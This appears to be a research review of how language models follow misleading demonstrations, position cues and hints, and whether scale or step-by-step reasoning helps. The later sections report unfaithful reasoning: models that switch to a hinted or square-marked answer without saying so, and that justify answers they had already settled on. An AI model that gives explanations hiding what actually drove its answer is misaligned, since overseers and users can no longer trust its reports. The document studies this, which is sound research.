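The demonstrations lowered the Qwen3 models' Reality Rate more than the stated theory did. Removing only the demonstrations raised it by 29.83 points on average, while removing only the theory raised it by 7.53. Removing both raised it by 43.82, so the models could often give the real answer when nothing in the prompt suggested another one.

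Li and colleagues also looked for the part of Qwen3-4B that lets demonstrations push it towards the false answer. They selected later-layer neurons that were more active with demonstrations than without, then reset them to their values without demonstrations. Resetting 50 neurons raised the real answer's raw score relative to the false answer's by 0.07. This changes the odds by only about 7%, so those neurons can explain very little of the effect.

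Several of the strongest models of mid-2026 also followed the false rule more often than not.

| Model | Real answer (%) | False rule's answer (%) | Reality Rate (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 49.57 | 40.43 | 55.08 |
| Kimi K3 | 40.31 | 49.71 | 44.78 |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 39.17 | 53.23 | 42.39 |
| GLM-5.3 | 37.37 | 54.51 | 40.67 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 33.40 | 56.54 | 37.13 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 12.86 | 81.94 | 13.56 |

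Five of the six did better than every Qwen3 base model for which the paper gives a figure, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did much worse. These models differ in training as well as size, so the table can't isolate the effect of either. But it doesn't support the idea that reliance on misleading demonstrations simply grows as models become more capable.

### Is following the false rule a mistake?

A user who supplies a formula, works through three examples and asks for a fourth may well want the model to apply the formula, in which case 24 N is the right answer. The case for 24 N is even stronger with a base model, because it is trained to continue a document as its author would, and this author would write 24.

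Li and colleagues designed the prompts to contain hints that the rule doesn't apply. In the mechanics example, the user presents a theory of their own, believes that it describes actual physical objects, and asks for the "actual average net force" on a real object. A user with a sincere false belief about physics would be better off with a correction. But the word "actual" is a weaker hint than it first appears, because the prompt also defines the user's invented "motion force" as the object's actual average net force, so the question repeats a term that the theory has already redefined.

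Other tests instead reward a model for following the prompt. In Redefine, another task from the Inverse Scaling Prize, the prompt redefines π as 462 and asks for its first digit. McKenzie and colleagues count 4 as correct and 3 as wrong. This is compatible with the earlier test if a model should accept a definition but reject a false claim about the world. A model that scores well on only one of the two tests may just have a general tendency to follow prompts or to distrust them. Similarly, researchers usually treat following demonstrations with reversed labels as a sign of skill, but it may just reflect a general tendency to follow prompts.

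A helpful answer to the mechanics question could give both numbers and explain the difference, but FakeContext-Bench has no category for this. If a response contains both answers, an automatic scorer tries to identify the one the response settles on. Li and colleagues had people check 100 such responses. The scorer matched their judgments on all 43 that settled on the false rule's answer, but on only 47 of the 54 that settled on the real-world answer. The published Reality Rates may therefore be slightly too low for models that discuss both.

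These objections make it hard to treat the Reality Rate as a measure of error. They matter less for comparing models that answered the same prompts, and a model with a low score is still unlikely to point out a false premise.

### Training a model to judge whether a rule applies

Li and colleagues propose Jurisdiction In-Context Learning (J-ICL), a training method to teach models when to follow demonstrations. It pairs prompts that have the same question and correct answer. The demonstrations in one prompt follow the rule that applies to the question, while those in the other follow an altered rule. The second prompt also includes an explanation that the altered rule is not in force.

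In one pair of prompts, the model must count how many times a letter occurs in a sentence. The demonstrations in the first prompt are counted correctly. Those in the second follow someone's proposal to add 1 to every count, but according to the prompt, the proposal has not replaced ordinary counting. The correct answer to both prompts is therefore 6, although the altered demonstrations suggest 7. Other pairs contain two versions of the misleading prompt, with different rules, wording or arrangements of the demonstrations. Training uses only the model's final answer, with no separate label for whether the rule applies.

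The researchers compared J-ICL with symbol tuning and with MetaICL, which trains models on many tasks presented through demonstrations. The table shows the Reality Rate as a percentage.

| Model | Before training | MetaICL | Symbol tuning | J-ICL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 27.66 | 22.89 | 26.40 | 27.43 |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.51 | 24.26 | 9.77 | 33.95 |
| Qwen3-14B | 24.12 | 22.32 | 8.30 | 36.87 |
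| Llama 3.1 8B | 20.50 | 4.28 | 20.25 | 43.33 |

All three methods improved ordinary in-context learning, and J-ICL had the highest ICLEval scores. But MetaICL lowered the Reality Rate in every model. Symbol tuning, which helps models learn arbitrary and reversed labels, lowered it drastically in the two larger Qwen3 models. Training that always rewards a model for following demonstrations doesn't teach it when to disregard them.

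J-ICL raised the Reality Rate in three of the four models and barely changed it in Qwen3-4B. Within Qwen3, the gain grew with size, from about zero at 4 billion parameters to 6.4 points at 8 billion and 12.8 at 14 billion. Larger models may therefore learn the distinction more easily once training includes it, though three sizes are too few to establish a trend. Even after J-ICL, all four models gave the false rule's answer more often than the real rule's.

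Most of the benefit came from training on prompts with rules that don't apply. When Li and colleagues removed all these prompts from the training of Qwen3-8B, the model's Reality Rate was 17.25%, lower than before training. When they kept the prompts but didn't present them in matched pairs, the rate was 32.66%, only 1.3 points below that of the full method.

A model could also score well after this training by rejecting any rule that the prompt calls private or unofficial. To check, the researchers wrote two versions of every benchmark prompt, one calling the rule private and the other calling it official. Both said explicitly that the rule applied to the question. The trained Qwen3-8B model gave the same answer to both versions in 96.8% of cases, so it had not just learned to distrust the word "private". These prompts stated outright whether the rule applied, while the mechanics prompt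 leaves the model to work that out from a sincere author's mistaken belief. Rewording such statements across the whole benchmark reduced J-ICL's average gain from 6.4 points to 5.1.

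## When do greater size and step-by-step reasoning reduce reliance on spurious cues?

In FakeContext-Bench and Hindsight Neglect, the demonstrations support a misleading rule. Other cues come from pretraining and can affect an answer even when the prompt contains no demonstrations. For example, a model may have learned that famous mountains tend to be high, or that one sentence usually follows from another that contains all its words. On one set of sentence pairs, base GPT-3 mostly gave the answer that word overlap suggested.

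A larger model may learn a misleading rule from demonstrations more readily, but it may also be better at using facts that contradict a cue from pretraining. Larger models mostly do better in experiments on pretrained cues. Written reasoning has less consistent effects, and in some tasks longer reasoning is associated with more attention to the wrong information.

### Comparing rivers, mountains and cities

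*Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut* (Lehmann, Lee and colleagues, 2025) asked models questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" The questions covered ten attributes, including building height and city population. The ten models had 1 to 32 billion parameters and came from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families. Each pair appeared in both orders and in six wordings, three of which asked for the smaller item.

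The researchers also asked each model for the length of each river, the height of each building and so on. They worded each question three ways and kept the estimate the model was most confident in. These estimates imply an answer to every comparison, so they could check whether a model's choices agreed with its own estimates.

Ranking items by a model's numerical estimates gave substantially more correct answers than asking the model to compare them, and the smallest models' comparisons were barely better than chance. Comparisons improved with model size, but the estimates did not always improve. Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B gave more accurate estimates than much larger models but compared items less accurately. Better knowledge therefore can't fully explain why larger models compared items better.

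Lehmann and colleagues tested three cues that might have influenced the choices:

- the order of the two items in the question
- their popularity, which they estimated from page views
- how closely each name is associated with words such as "longest", according to a standard set of word representations

These cues are often useful. Mount Everest, for example, is famous because it is the highest mountain. The researchers therefore selected comparisons in which each cue pointed to the right answer exactly half the time, independently of the other cues and of the model's own numbers.

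Order had a stronger effect than popularity or word association in every model. Qwen3-1.7B was almost twice as likely to be right when the correct item was in the position it favoured. Popularity raised the chance of a correct answer by about 10% to 25% when it pointed to the correct item, and word association by about 5% to 15%. In the largest models, having the right numbers raised that chance by about 50%. In most of the smaller and medium-sized models, order mattered more than the numbers.

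A simple regression can combine the cues to predict which item a model will choose:

$$P(\text{first item}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b_0+b_1p+b_2s)}}.$$

Here $p$ records whether the first item is more popular, and $s$ whether its name is more closely associated with words for large values. The constant $b_0$ captures any preference for the first or second position. This regression predicted the smallest models' choices better than the models' own numbers did. For larger models, the numbers predicted choices better, though the regression was still competitive. The comparison somewhat favours the regression because it was fitted to each model's choices, while ranking by the model's numbers involves no fitting.

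Larger models also used their numerical estimates more selectively. When the estimates conflicted with the cues, the gap between the two estimates was wider in cases where the model followed the estimates than in cases where it followed the cues. The difference was about 0.79 standard deviations at 32 billion parameters and about 0.04 at 1 billion. Lehmann and colleagues conclude that larger models choose strategically between knowledge and shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that a model adds up the evidence from its estimates and from the cues, so that a wide gap would outweigh the cues and a narrow one would not. A larger model would then only need to give its estimates more weight, without choosing a strategy.

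Written reasoning raised accuracy by 5 to 9 percentage points in the three Qwen3 models tested with it, and raised agreement with the models' own numbers by nearly as much. But agreement still fell short of the nearly 100% expected if the models had simply retrieved both numbers and compared them. In a sample of the reasoning, the researchers found many cases in which the model seemed to settle on an answer first and then produce numbers to justify it.

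Step-by-step reasoning doesn't reliably remove the influence of option order. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates how much an option's position influences the choices of four models with 8 or 9 billion parameters. The estimated effect grew in all four when they wrote out their reasoning. In Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it rose from 0.17 to 2.63, and in Qwen3 8B it also changed direction. Reasoning also generally made the models' choices more deterministic, which may have inflated these estimates without making position matter more relative to the options' content.

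### Several cues in one input

A model that can resist one cue learned in pretraining may still fail when several cues point to the same wrong answer. Sun, Kan and colleagues (2025) tested this with pairs of sentences in *Large Language Models Are Still Misled by Simple Bias Ensembles*. The model had to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither ("neutral").

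The test uses sentence pairs with five cues that make models more likely to answer "entailment". For the first four cues, the second sentence is shorter than the first, contains a word such as "might", shares most of its words with the first, and is close to it in meaning. The fifth cue is a stereotype, where the first sentence names a mostly male occupation and the second uses "he". Every pair in one set of 6,000 has all five cues, and every pair in another set has a random three. Each label is correct for a third of the pairs, so guessing would give 33.3% accuracy.

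The table shows accuracy in per cent. A later revision of the paper added the newer models.

| Model | Three cues | Three cues, with reasoning | Five cues | Five cues, with reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.6 | not tested | 34.2 | not tested |
| Gemma 3 27B | 71.8 | not tested | 46.7 | not tested |
| Qwen3 235B | 68.6 | 71.4 | 53.2 | 53.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 77.5 | 81.7 | 54.7 | 56.2 |
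| GPT-5.1 | 70.7 | 87.9 | 55.8 | 57.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 81.9 | 82.3 | 61.1 | 63.4 |

Size generally helped, but Gemma did better with three cues than the much larger Qwen3 model. In a cleaner comparison of Qwen3 models with 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters, the larger ones gave "entailment" a slightly lower average probability on the five-cue pairs.

Reasoning helped very little with five cues. Three ordinary demonstrations, one per label, helped Gemma more, raising its accuracy from 46.7% to 59.6%, but they raised Qwen3's by only 3.7 points.

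The low scores with five cues may partly reflect how the neutral pairs are worded. In these pairs, the first sentence describes what someone with a unisex name did, and the second says that "he" might have done it. The correct label is "neutral" only because the first sentence doesn't give the person's gender. Many readers would assume that "he" is the person just named and answer "entailment". A model that answered this way and got everything else right would score 66.7%, only slightly above Claude Opus 4.7's best result.

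Uncertainty about how literally to read the pronoun may also explain why reasoning raised GPT-5.1's accuracy by 17.2 points with three cues but only 1.3 with five, since longer reasoning doesn't resolve that uncertainty. But the pronoun can't explain all the errors, because the models also made many more mistakes on contradictory pairs than on pairs where entailment was correct.

### Longer reasoning and irrelevant details

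Gema and colleagues found that the reasoning models they tested had little trouble with Hindsight Neglect. They also designed tasks to find out when longer reasoning does harm. In one, they tell the model that you have an apple and an orange, add irrelevant probabilities or computer code, and ask how many fruits you have. The correct answer is always 2.

The researchers varied the length of reasoning either by asking for more or less of it, or by collecting five answers to the same question and sorting them by length. Results differed by model family. When questions included irrelevant maths, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85% and 90% as its reasoning got longer. With irrelevant code, it fell to about 80%. OpenAI's o3 was more stable with the maths, and improved with the code when asked for more reasoning.

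DeepSeek R1 had the largest drop in accuracy. With five irrelevant maths statements in the prompt, about 70% of its shortest answers were right, compared with 30% of its longest. But this drop appeared only when the researchers sorted answers by length, not when they asked for more reasoning. A model may write more when it is already making mistakes, so a long answer can be a symptom of the error instead of its cause. The decline in Claude Opus 4 is better evidence that more reasoning lowers accuracy, because it also appeared when the researchers controlled the amount of reasoning.

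The same caution applies to *Lost in the Noise*, which also sorted five answers per question by length. Without distracting text, longer answers were more accurate on two benchmarks and less accurate on two others. With distractors that resembled relevant material, longer answers were less accurate on all four benchmarks in every model tested.

O3 had more trouble with familiar-looking questions. Gema and colleagues wrote trivial questions that resemble famous puzzles. One describes the birthday paradox for people in a room, then asks how many rooms there are. Adding irrelevant statements improved o3's accuracy. Gema and colleagues suggest that the additions made the puzzle harder to recognise, so o3 answered the actual question instead of the puzzle. If so, the misleading cue was the familiar wording, which o3 would have learned in training.

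In another task, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, correlating at 0.73 with actual grades. Without examples, Claude Opus 4 relied mainly on study time when it answered immediately, but gave more weight to sleep and stress as it reasoned longer. Longer reasoning also made predictions worse in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and o3-mini, while Qwen3-32B improved and several other models showed no clear trend.

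Eight or sixteen randomly chosen examples largely corrected the problem. All the models made smaller errors, and Claude's predictions stayed closely tied to study time no matter how long it reasoned. Less representative examples might not have helped as much.

These tasks are unusual by design. On standard arithmetic tests, including one with irrelevant sentences, models stayed accurate with longer reasoning.

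### Answers in the same place and marked answers

Demonstrations can also suggest an answer through its position. In 2023, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave models multiple-choice demonstrations whose correct answer was always A, and had the models write out their reasoning. Models tended to copy such patterns even before written reasoning was in use. In a factual test with four demonstrations, Zhao and colleagues found that a 2.7-billion-parameter GPT-3 model repeated one of the four example answers 50.2% of the time, though repetition was correct only 24.7% of the time.

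Recent models seem to resist short patterns. In *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 100 medical questions, each after three demonstrations whose answer was always B. When B was wrong, the models chose it only 1% or 2% of the time. Three demonstrations make a weak pattern, though, compared with the 25 that Han and colleagues used in their test with A.

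The models were much less resistant to an explicit hint. When the prompt stated that a particular wrong option was correct, GPT-5 chose it 74% of the time, Claude 80% and Gemini 85%. They had answered 86% to 92% of the questions correctly without any cue, so most of these errors can't be due to ignorance. Claude mentioned the hint in about half of these cases, and the other two almost never did.

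Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, compared three reasoning models with ordinary counterparts. In one test, a black square marked the right answer in every demonstration but a possibly wrong option in the final question. In another, a demonstration gave the wrong answer to the question the model had to answer. All the models wrote out their reasoning, so the comparison concerns the effect of special training in reasoning rather than the effect of reasoning step by step.

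The table gives the percentage of answers that switched to the suggested option. The last column gives the share of switches to the black square in which the model's explanation cited the square as an influence.

| Model | Switched to black square | Switched to wrong example answer | Explained the square's influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 20.4 | 15.2 | 0.8 |
| DeepSeek R1 (reasoning) | 12.9 | 9.5 | 25.2 |
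| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 15.1 | 20.2 | 0.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking (reasoning) | 21.6 | 21.8 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 13.9 | 7.4 | 0.6 |
| QwQ 32B Preview (reasoning) | 15.8 | 15.4 | 17.1 |

Training in reasoning reduced the influence of the cues in the DeepSeek pair but not in the other two pairs. It made all three models much more likely to mention the influence of the square. This would help a user who reads the reasoning, although the models still did not mention the square in most cases.

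Some of the reasoning suggests that the models didn't treat the square as a distraction. Gemini worked out that one option was correct, but chose the one marked with the square because it inferred that the user wanted that answer. More reasoning about the question itself would not have changed that choice.

### Skipped steps in a synthetic task

Written steps can help only if the final answer depends on them. To study when this happens, Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained small transformers on arithmetic that wraps around at 97. Each example had a problem, one intermediate step and an answer, such as

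$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\to\; 18 - 19 \;\to\; 96.$$

They added random errors to some problems and some intermediate steps in the training data. They then replaced the first number in the model's intermediate step, the 18 in this example, and checked whether the final answer changed. If it didn't, the model had probably skipped the step and worked directly from the problem.

When 1% of the problems and 10% of the steps contained errors, the model first learned to use the steps and reached about 90% accuracy. Later in training, it learned to ignore the steps, which raised its accuracy to about 99% because the problems contained fewer errors than the steps. A five-layer model started ignoring the steps sooner than a three-layer one.

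Wang and colleagues also argue that shortcuts encourage models to skip intermediate steps. They changed the task to $(a-b)\times c$, with arithmetic that wraps around at 38, and defined a shortcut as any problem in which $c$ is 0, 2 or 19. If $c$ is 0, the answer is always 0, and if $c$ is 19, the answer is 0 or 19. If $c$ is 2, the answer can be any even number, so this case is barely a shortcut. On these problems, the model's final answer depended less on the intermediate step.

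But a model that never skipped a step would also keep its answer more often on the shortcut problems, because when $c$ is 0, multiplying by it gives 0 whatever the intermediate number is. If all values are equally likely, such a model would keep its answer after about 52% of random replacements on the shortcut problems, compared with 8% on all problems. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that unreliable steps encourage skipping than that shortcuts do.

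### When reasoning uses the right information

Reasoning helps most when it produces a fact or calculation that settles the question, as in the river comparisons and the bets in Hindsight Neglect.

Even when a model works out the correct value, it may not give that value as its answer. *Pattern over Pixels* (2026) tested models on screenshots in which one element broke a repeated pattern. In many cases, the models described the odd element and estimated its correct value, but then answered with the value that fitted the pattern. Longer reasoning was associated with less of this bias, but with diminishing gains in accuracy.

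Step-by-step reasoning helps less when the hard part is deciding what is relevant. A model that uses everything in the prompt can find a plausible role for a stray probability or a student's sleep, and longer reasoning gives it more chances to do so. In the grade predictions, representative examples helped because they showed how study time and grades were actually related. For the black square, a clearer instruction would probably help more than a larger model or longer reasoning, because the prompt doesn't specify whether to follow the mark.
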